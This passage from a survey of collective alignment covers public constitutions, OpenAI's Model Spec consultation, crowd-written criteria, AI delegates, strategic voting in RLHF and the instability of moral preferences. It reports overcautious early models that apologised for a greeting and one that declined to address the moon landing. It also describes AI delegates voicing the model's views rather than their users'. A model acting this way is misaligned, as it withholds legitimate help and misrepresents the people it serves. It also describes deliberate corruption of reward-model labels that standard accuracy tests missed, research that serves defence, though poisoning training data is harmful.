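Three researchers independently merged similar statements and then resolved their differences, so that an idea wouldn't get extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing the others' statements. They reduced six statements about harm to three principles, and ten about objectivity to four. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and isn't sure it made the right trade-off. The duplicates might have shown that many people cared about the same thing, unlike the near-duplicate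 answers in preference training, which reflected the habits of a language model.

The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction to the grader. Changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful" made little difference. But participants had also agreed that the AI should *never* provide information unless it is very confident, and the researchers reworded this in the constitution as an instruction to choose the response *least likely* to do so. The grader can follow that instruction even when both responses break the original rule.

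Nobody voted on what to do when principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues left this to the model. For example, the public's principle about balanced information would favour the neutral answer on assisted dying, while its principle about respecting human autonomy might favour the answer that assisted dying isn't wrong.

Anthropic also used the same prompts to train on both constitutions, which it calls "likely a mistake". A principle will have little effect if none of the prompts involves the issue it covers, however many people voted for it. The first models were also so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for being inappropriate and harmful. The developers fixed this by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data, which also affected how much the public's principles counted.

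### How the public's model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. Both were about the size of Claude Instant, a small model at the time. The last two rows show Elo scores, which summarise how often people preferred each model in direct comparisons.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
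|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

A gap of 22 Elo points means the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the gap barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

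The public's model relied less on stereotypes than the other model in all nine categories of a bias test, especially disability. That fits the public's constitution, which put more emphasis on accessibility. The public's constitution also put more emphasis on objectivity. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

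On political survey questions, the public's model gave answers 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Following the public's principles is a different goal from copying its opinions, and participants may have wanted this result, since people can have strong political opinions and still prefer a chatbot that keeps out of politics.

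None of these tests measured whether the model followed each principle, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that this question was still open. The experiment is decent evidence that changing the constitution changes the model, but it doesn't show how faithfully the model follows the principles people voted for.

### OpenAI's survey

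OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, inferring principles from judgments about answers. Its public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI selected the prompts, and participants had to be able to read English.

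To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. However, the 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this reading, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

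The researchers turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated version missed, including what participants wanted when a user hinted at suicide. But one person couldn't read all the responses from a much larger public.

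OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants hadn't considered. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the project, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new version allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

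According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that had substantial support. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale targeting. It postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

These are sensible reasons, and ranking four answers to one prompt gave people no cause to think about mass persuasion. But OpenAI adopted a clarification and held back the changes that would have allowed users more than it was ready to, so the survey was more like a consultation than a vote. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

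### Criteria written by the crowd

The same participants also rated and wrote criteria for good answers, which OpenAI researchers later released as a dataset, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria, but they did not rate each other's. Language models filtered out unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

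The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants favoured leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but they also favoured including relevant Islamic context. For a shorter version, language models select and merge criteria, with human review, to produce up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. This version kept neither of the conflicting criteria for the polygyny prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

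For the full version, an answer's score is

Σ r̄ · n^(1/4)

divided by the highest achievable total. The sum runs over the criteria that the answer meets, r̄ is a criterion's average rating, and n is the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 contributes just as much. This formula favours people who write their own criteria, since they will usually rate them highly. The shorter version simply counts the share of criteria that an answer meets.

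Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions with 982 people, 297 of them new, who ranked three answers to each of 140 prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons. The researchers also averaged each answer's position across participants, which is equivalent to a Borda count, and the scores matched the resulting order on about 75% of pairs. One of the three answers was a rewrite based on the criteria, so the test partly shows that people liked answers written to meet those criteria.

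They also scored five models from the GPT-5 family. All scored above 50%. Models that reason before answering did better than their chat versions, and an internal model that was more likely to comply with harmful requests came last.

One example shows how much depends on which criteria are selected and how responses are scored. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Two of the four criteria are hard to reconcile, since one is to avoid expressing personal opinions and the other is to affirm that same-sex relationships are morally as legitimate as others. GPT-5's chat version got credit for both, although its sample script left a blank for the family's own belief.

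### AI delegates

Reading and voting on hundreds of statements takes more time than most people will give. One response is to let an AI agent take part on a person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website that does this. Like the delegates in the moral parliament, the agents represent someone else's values, but the people they speak for can read and correct what they say.

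An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join a discussion, write an opinion, propose a statement for the group to adopt, and rank everyone's proposals, all without asking the user again. The Schulze method picks the winning proposal. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and resolves cycles by comparing the sizes of the majorities. When a new proposal arrives, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it.

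By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents represented their users faithfully, so they looked at how varied the opinions were. Within a discussion, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

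This suggests that the agents were partly expressing the language model's views instead of the users'. However, only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and differences between users or topics could explain some of the gap. The food donation study was a better test because it compared each person's model with that person's later choices.

Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Those who complained often said that the agent had overstated their view. One changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". The agents' instructions forbade hedging, which may have contributed. Corrections updated an agent's notes for the future but did not change its existing contributions to other discussions.

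Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten discussions. Two language models judged which statements the agents would recognise as their own, and the Schulze winners did best. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same rankings came close, so the voting rule made little difference. But the winning statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. The judges worked from the agents' notes and opinions, so they would have repeated any mistake an agent had made about its user.

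### Who has the final say

No public vote in these projects was binding on a deployed model. Anthropic told participants it would use their rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and it trained a research model on them. But according to its post about the project, Claude, the model it offered to customers, relied on a constitution curated by employees. CoVal is a tool for research and diagnosis, and the statements that win on Habermolt don't control any model.

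OpenAI's survey came closest, because it changed a document that guides deployed models, but the company still made the decision. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes collective alignment as a way to gather public feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The company also says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so even an adopted change may not show up in their behaviour.

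To make a public vote binding, a developer would have to commit in advance to accepting the result and then check that the model follows it. OpenAI has begun the checking by releasing tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Spec. Neither company's account of its project includes an advance commitment.

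## Strategic votes

A *strategic vote* misreports the voter's preference to get a better result. People would have more reason to vote this way if a developer committed to a binding public vote, and the Borda count gives them plenty of opportunities. Ethical theories can't vote strategically, although the networks that voted on their behalf in Nash voting learned tactics.

### Burying the compromise

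Borda elects B in the 60/40 profile, but the majority prefers A. These voters already rank A first, so they can't give it more points, but they can take points from B by pretending it is their last choice.

| Reported by the 60% | Reported by the 40% | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C (honest) | B over C over A (honest) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| A over C over B | B over C over A (honest) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A |
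| A over C over B | C over B over A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | C |
| A over B over C (honest) | C over B over A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |

The trick works if the minority votes honestly. But the minority prefers C to A, so it can respond by pretending to like C best. C then wins, although every voter prefers B to C. In the photograph case, the platform would remove the post even though all its users would prefer a warning screen.

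None of the four rows is stable, because in each row, one group would do better by switching to its other ballot. If the whole majority buries B, it risks ending up with its last choice. A well-organised majority can avoid this by having half its members bury B and the other half vote honestly. A then gets at least 1.2 points and neither B nor C can get more than 1.1, whatever the minority does.

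In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh list other problems with strategic voting, including wasted effort, a disadvantage for less informed voters and a loss of information. The third row is an extreme case of lost information, because every ballot ranks removing the post above adding a warning even though every voter prefers the warning.

### What the theorems rule out

Another voting rule might be harder to manipulate, but hardly any rule is immune. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*. It covers rules that accept any combination of rankings and always pick exactly one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, such a rule either has a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or is *manipulable*, meaning that in at least one situation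 some voter gains by misreporting their ranking. The theorem doesn't establish how common those situations are.

A rule that never rewards misreporting is *strategyproof*. Majority rule is strategyproof when there are two options. With more options, the theorem does not apply if preferences follow the pattern in Black's result, where people like an option less the further it lies from their favourite on a scale. Choosing the median voter's favourite is then strategyproof. The 60/40 profile fits this pattern and its median voter's favourite is A, so using this rule means giving up the compromise that the Borda count would select.

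Allowing rules to use chance only slightly widens the set of strategyproof rules. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into a lottery over the options is a random mixture of two types: rules where only one voter's ballot matters, and rules where only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below the same alternative, only random dictatorship remains, possibly with unequal chances for different voters.

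One such mixture uses Borda scores. It draws a voter and two options at random, and chooses whichever of the two the voter prefers. Each option's chance of winning is then proportional to its Borda score, which gives A 40%, B 47% and C 13%. If the majority buries B, A stays at 40%, B falls to 27% and C rises to 33%, so the majority only hurts itself. The incentive to lie therefore comes from always choosing the highest scorer, not from the Borda scores themselves. But the lottery also gives C a 13% chance of winning even though everyone prefers B to C.

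Voters can manipulate maximal lotteries too. In the earlier example where maximal lotteries fail monotonicity, the 10% who rank C over B over A could falsely rank A above B. That would change the chances of A, B and C from 25%, 50% and 25% to 20%, 40% and 40%. Their favourite becomes more likely and their last choice less likely, so they are better off however strongly they feel about each option.

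### From elections to preference training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the hidden Borda count in RLHF can give annotators a reason to misreport. But annotators compare answers in pairs instead of submitting a ranking. To bury the neutral answer on assisted dying, someone who favours A would have to mark C, "it is wrong", as better whenever the two are paired.

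Burying B to help A takes more knowledge than most annotators have. They would need to know which answer is A's main rival, roughly how other people are voting, and whether the developer keeps the vote shares. If training uses majority labels, A already wins and burying B achieves nothing. The developer also chooses the comparisons, so the annotator may never see the pair that matters.

Because the reward model generalises, a false label can also change the scores of answers to prompts that the annotator never saw, which makes its effect wider and harder to predict. An annotator who marks C above B only to defeat neutrality may also raise the scores of answers that condemn other things, including some that the annotator approves of.

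An organised group would also need to control enough of the data. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the labels for reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted to halve the reward signal, which is a lot for any group to control. But the models' accuracy on standard comparisons hardly changed, so a developer relying on that test could miss the damage. A group that cared about a single topic might need only a large share of the labels on that topic, which a small number of people could supply.

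### The price of a strategyproof method

Fitting a separate model to each annotator doesn't stop annotators from gaining by lying. In a small example from Kleine Buening and colleagues (the feature names are mine), one annotator cares only about an answer's detail and a second only about its warmth. Answer *a* scores ½ on both, while answer *b* scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, a method that maximises total value picks *a*, by 1 to ¾. But if the first pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, *a*'s reported total falls to ½ and *b* wins with ¾. The first annotator's true value rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to protect the least satisfied group.

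In a more extreme example, one annotator reduces average welfare almost to zero by claiming to care enormously about a feature that nobody values. This requires the liar's reported preference to be as strong as everyone else's combined. Scaling each person's weights to the same length would prevent this lie, but not manipulation in general.

Making the method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that person and nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99. Random dictatorship produces a total value of 1, while the shared second choice would produce 99. The main alternative that Gibbard's theorem allows is drawing pairs of answers at random,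 which will rarely include a good compromise if there are many answers.

One partial solution is to estimate each annotator's weights, take the median for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data. This assumes the system can raise or lower each feature independently. If the weights were known exactly, an annotator who likes detail would then have no reason to lie, because either the median weight on detail is already positive or reporting a stronger liking won't make it positive. Because the weights are estimated, a small incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons.

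A language model probably doesn't meet that condition, since more detail usually means a longer answer. The method is also supposed to approach the best average welfare as the number of annotators grows, but this requires the median weight to be close to the average. If most annotators slightly like a feature and a large minority strongly dislikes it, the median and the average can have opposite signs, no matter how many annotators take part.

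Developers could instead reward workers for honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a way to weight workers' feedback over time so that telling the truth earns more influence or money than lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier scheme of this type that tries to identify the most accurate annotator. That makes sense when there is a correct answer, but on a moral question it could treat honest workers with minority views as inaccurate.

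### Measuring a model by its impact

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a setting in which honesty costs less. They treat a system's work as a long series of choices between two options. For each case z, let α_z be the difference between the options' features. A model with weights θ picks the first option with probability σ(α_z · θ), and its *impact* is

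ψ = E[α_z · (σ(α_z · θ) − ½)]

where E averages over the cases that the system will face. The impact is a list of numbers showing how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. A person with weights θ_n gains θ_n · ψ compared with the coin toss, so anyone's welfare can be calculated from this one list.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a voting rule is strategyproof if it settles each case separately and an extra vote for an option never lowers that option's chance of winning. Lying about one case can't improve that case's result for the liar, and it doesn't affect the others. Gibbard's theorems don't apply because they require a rule to handle any ranking of the outcomes, whereas here each person's values add up across cases.

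Ordinary RLHF can also be strategyproof in this setting. If the training cases match those the system will face, the fitted model has the same effect as picking a random annotator for each case and copying their choice. Annotators then have no reason to mark anything but the option they prefer. The Borda lottery relies on the same principle and has the same limit. Once developers train a policy to favour the highest-scoring answer out of many, annotators can again gain by dishonestly marking down a rival to their favourite.

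Annotators who waver have a simpler way to gain influence. Someone with a slight preference for A might honestly choose it 62% of the time. By choosing it every time, they increase A's share without needing to know how others vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that this exaggeration always benefits the annotator when labels are noisy. The person does prefer A, so this is hardly a lie, but it hides how little they care. In the earlier assisted dying example with η = 5, B beat A because the majority often wavered between them. If the majority stopped wavering, A would win with at least 60% of the votes.

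The researchers also measured the losses from random dictatorship on real preferences. They showed that one fixed model can match its expected effect on everyone's welfare, or come arbitrarily close, so no one needs to be drawn at random. The losses below are shares of the highest possible average gain over a coin toss. The majority margin is the average gap between the two sides' shares of the vote, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83 to 17.

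| Preferences about | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses are substantial but far from the worst case. On chatbot data from 2,387 annotators, random dictatorship still kept about three quarters of the possible gain. The loss was larger where people disagreed more, which is also where they would have the most reason to manipulate another rule.

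Random dictatorship, RLHF and maximising average welfare each left some of the chatbot annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also calculated the best model that keeps everyone above a chosen minimum. The minimum gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it, which protects them if they report honestly but could also reward people for exaggerating how badly a model treats them.

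### Who has a reason to manipulate?

Paid annotators have little to gain from voting strategically. Their pay doesn't normally depend on what the chatbot later says about assisted dying, and each person supplies a tiny share of the data. Carelessness is probably a bigger problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive annotators alongside strategic and ideologically motivated ones. Developers can test contractors with questions whose answers they already know, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that this isn't feasible with anonymous users. Such tests also work poorly for moral questions, where they could exclude honest dissenters.

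In public votes, by contrast, people may take part precisely to change the result. Anthropic's participants were told that their rules would instruct its chatbot, and about a tenth of them could block a statement if they all belonged to the smaller group. Because the constitution had a fixed length, blocking one statement made room for another, so someone who understood the method could have had a reason to vote against a principle they mildly supported.

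AI delegates could make strategic voting easier. For some voting rules, finding a false ballot that gets the voter a better result is computationally hard in the worst case, but Conitzer and Walsh warn that it may be easy in typical cases. Under the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, even a coalition can find such ballots efficiently if it knows the other votes.

None of this work is evidence that annotators or organised groups have voted strategically to change a model. The theorems prove that voters can sometimes gain by lying, Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed their examples, and Wu corrupted the labels on purpose. Wojtowicz and colleagues screened bots out of the public Moral Machine data, but a bot's answers may be noise rather than an attempt to influence anything.

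Strategic voting would be hard to spot in ordinary data because a strategic label looks like an honest one from somebody with different views. A developer could test for it by randomly assigning people to a binding or an advisory vote on the same statements. More extreme ballots in the binding vote, or more people ranking popular compromises last in it, would suggest strategic voting.

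## Whether an honest vote expresses the voter's values

Honest annotators can still mislead a developer, because they only choose between two options. The developer has to infer from that choice what they think is right, or what they care about.

### Choices, judgments and values

Suppose Nadia is answering a survey about kidney transplants. Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has waited one year. Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited six. It is her fiftieth comparison of the session, and she makes her *choice* by clicking on A because 20 is more than 10. If someone asked her who should get the kidney, she would stop to think and give her *moral judgment* that B should, having waited longer. Waiting time matters to her only because long periods on dialysis are dangerous. Her *value* is helping whoever needs the kidney most urgently. If A's health were failing faster than B's,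 that value would count against her judgment.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses "value" in roughly this sense. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion is a value.

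The word "preference" can mean a tendency to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Researchers who run moral surveys usually mean the judgment. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues define moral preferences as views about the right thing to do when others could suffer serious harm, rather than views about what would benefit oneself. The usual method treats each answer as evidence of a hidden score that the person gives each option. This works only if the answers are fairly stable, the scoring formula resembles the person's reasoning, and the person can answer each case on its own.

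### Noise or a change of mind?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared every time, with the patients and their characteristics reordered to make them harder to recognise. Three of the six were uncontroversial (more than 90% of participants agreed) and three were controversial (less than 75% agreed).

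Participants departed from their more frequent answer 10 to 18% of the time on average in the controversial cases, and about 1% of the time or less in the uncontroversial cases in the second study. In one controversial case, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had no dependents. The answers split 53 to 47, and participants gave their more frequent answer about 86% of the time. Participants changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult or spent longer on.

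This is far from random. In the second study, participants saw each repeated case up to 20 times, and someone who answered by coin toss all 20 times would depart from their more frequent answer about 41% of the time. The effect on a vote depends on who switches answers. If 60% of voters usually favour A and everyone switches 14% of the time, A's share falls to about 57% and A still wins. But if only A's supporters switch, and they do so a quarter of the time, A gets 45% and loses.

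That calculation assumes that each person's usual answer is the right one to count, but some participants may have been changing their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment and analysed 404 people who completed at least three of its five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when many of the patients' characteristics favoured opposite choices. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the predictions of that person's two models matched on new cases, though the trend was weak.

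They then divided participants into four groups by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. The 196 people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Another 55 had unstable answers but stable models, and they kept weighing many characteristics in much the same way. The remaining 153 had unstable answers and unstable models, with weights that shifted a lot between sessions.

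Each pattern has more than one explanation. People who narrowed their attention may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Their clicks would look the same either way. For the 153 people whose weights kept shifting, part of the change could be an artefact of estimating eight weights from 60 answers. With that few answers, a person who answers somewhat at random will seem to have new weights every session, even if their views have stayed the same.

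Interviews are better at revealing a change of mind. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 Americans to explain their decisions about kidney patients. While giving their reasons, four changed their opinion about whether a characteristic mattered. One had said a patient's ability to work should be irrelevant, then decided it was a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. That looks like moral learning, and a developer who treated the change as noise and averaged the two answers would lose the better one.

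Models that vote on people's behalf also represent unsettled voters less accurately. In the study of 404 people, one type of model had an error rate on new cases 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For three of the four sessions used for training, the errors for the unstable group also grew with time. A virtual democracy would therefore tend to represent people with simple, settled views more faithfully than people who are still thinking.

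### Reasoning that doesn't fit a weighted sum

The Moral Machine system scored each outcome with a weighted sum of its features. In the interviews about kidneys, many people reasoned differently, and half of them used thresholds or other transformations. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, on the grounds that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. A weighted sum must give the second child the same weight as the first. Others thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some counted dependents only if they were young, so the weight of one characteristic depended on another.

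One participant compared years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and there are three patients:

- A would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- B would gain 16 years and has one.
- C would gain 12 years and has two.

B beats A and C beats B because the years are close in both pairs, so the rule goes by dependents. But A beats C because eight years is a large difference. One person applying one rule consistently has produced the same kind of cycle as three groups of voters who disagree, and no formula that gives each patient a single score can reproduce it. The interviewers didn't test for such cycles, and someone who noticed one might well revise the rule.

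Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed models that allow for some of this. The models process each characteristic with a learned rule, which could turn a number of dependents into a yes or no, and then combine the results with a fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry. They predicted kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier models. Accuracy alone is limited evidence about how people think, though, because two models can predict the same answers using different rules and then give different answers in an unusual case.

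More data won't fix a model that uses the wrong kind of formula. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents who followed a simple decision tree and tried to learn their views with a weighted sum. Even the closest weighted sum made many mistakes. Choosing the most informative questions helped little when the formula was badly wrong.

### Wishes about the whole rule

A *decision rule* assigns an outcome to every case a system might face. People vote on one case at a time, but some of their preferences are about the pattern of outcomes across cases. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), Flanigan and Si show that case-by-case votes can completely erase these preferences.

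In their model, a person has several *priorities*, each of which ranks whole decision rules. Priority j gives rule F a score u_j(F) and has a weight ω_j, and the weights add up to 1. When the person compares outcomes y and y′ in case x, the recommendation of priority j depends on the difference

Δ_j = u_j(F with y in case x) − u_j(F with y′ in case x)

while the rest of the rule stays fixed. If the priority is to save the larger group as often as possible, Δ_j is the same whatever the rule does elsewhere. If the priority is proportionality, it isn't.

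Here is a version of their argument with food donations. A food bank has two equal donations, and each can go to the north or the south side of town. Ruth wants each side to get half. She is asked whether the first donation should go north. She would say yes if the second were going south and no if it were going north. The question doesn't mention the second donation, and the two considerations are equally strong, so they cancel out.

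Ruth also slightly prefers short drives, which favour the north. That preference alone determines her answers, so she votes for the north both times. Suppose balance has a weight of 0.9 and scores 1 if the donations are split evenly and 0 otherwise. Short drives have a weight of 0.1 and a score equal to the share of donations that go north. The rule that fits her votes sends everything north and is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 to her. An even split would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95.

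Adding voters doesn't help, because if everyone in town had Ruth's values, the vote would be unanimous in both cases and nobody would want the result. Asking more questions doesn't help either, because Flanigan and Si proved that when a priority cancels out exactly in every case, no number of comparisons can reveal its weight, which could be anything from 0 to just under 1.

When the cancellation is only partial, the votes are actively misleading. Suppose Ruth cares only about proportionality, and the north is larger, so she wants it to get 60% of the food. Score each rule by taking the gap between each side's actual and target share, squaring the gaps, adding them up and putting a minus sign in front:

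| | Second donation goes north | Second donation goes south |
|---|---|---|
| First donation goes north | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| First donation goes south | −0.02 | −0.72 |

Sending the first donation north rather than south is better by 0.70 if the second goes south and worse by 0.30 if the second goes north, so it is better by 0.20 on average. The same is true of the second donation. Ruth therefore votes for the north both times, and a standard model in which she prefers to give the north everything fits her answers perfectly. But sending both donations north scores −0.32, while splitting them scores −0.02.

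The proof assumes that Ruth treats every possible destination of the other donation equally. A real voter might instead picture the town as it is now. If the south has been neglected, her concern for balance would lead her to vote for the south. But the model would treat her vote as a lasting preference for the south and keep favouring that side after the balance had been restored. Including background in the question, such as where the last ten donations went, would partly fix this. That is feasible for food donations but much harder for a chatbot, where a wish for equal treatment may concern millions of conversations.

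### "I cannot decide"

Flanigan and Si also proved that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models are special cases of their own model. In both, no priority depends on other cases and nobody is ever undecided. The second restriction matters because a person's priorities can conflict.

In a comparison, let s⁺ be the total weighted support for the first option from the priorities that favour it, and let s⁻ be the same for the second option. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, s⁺ − s⁻. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers might have s⁺ = 0.50 and s⁻ = 0.45. Someone choosing whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich might have s⁺ = 0.05 and s⁻ = 0. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the model predicts the same answers. But the first person is in *conflict*, with strong reasons on both sides, and the second is *indifferent*.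 Flanigan and Si define a person as indifferent if the total, s⁺ + s⁻, is below some threshold, and as in conflict if the total is above that threshold but the difference is small compared with the total.

When people have to pick one option, indifference and inner conflict look alike. A vote should probably count them differently, because someone who doesn't care loses nothing by being overruled, while someone who is torn has a serious objection to either result. Flanigan and Si suggest that reports of indifference could show where compromise is easy, and reports of conflict could show where a decision is morally hard.

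Conflict seems to be common. Flanigan and Si used a language model to help search the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. They found at least one sign in 18 of the interviews. One participant chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," but a survey would have recorded only the choice.

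Flanigan and Si tested how forced answers affect a learned model by simulating people who weighed five features of five candidates. The learner assumed the Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people used another method whenever they were undecided. The losses below are shares of the gap in value between the best and worst available choices.

| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
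|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers therefore did little harm in typical cases, but the learned rule could go badly wrong in rare ones. The errors in the estimated weights were also larger than the average losses suggest, at 14 to 24% of the maximum.

Letting simulated people answer "I cannot decide" made learning much faster. At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100, on a scale where the maximum is 2. With forced answers, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though they resolved their indecision exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided answers was worse still, with an error of 0.34. An undecided answer helps because it shows that the reasons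 on the two sides are nearly balanced, or that there is little reason either way, whereas an ordinary vote shows only which side is ahead. Asking people whether they were in conflict or indifferent barely changed the speed of learning.

In these simulations, people report their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real participants might use the extra button to avoid thinking. The learner also picked its questions to be as informative as possible, so the benefit could be smaller in an ordinary survey. When indecision was extreme, forced answers sometimes did better.

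### Are preferences the wrong target?

Better ballots of this kind would not satisfy Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the target at all, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons. A preference shows only that a person considers one option better than another. A developer has to know the reason for it to extend it to a new case in a way that the person would endorse. A model that learned only that Nadia favours patients who have waited longer would choose wrongly, by her own standard, if A's health were failing faster.

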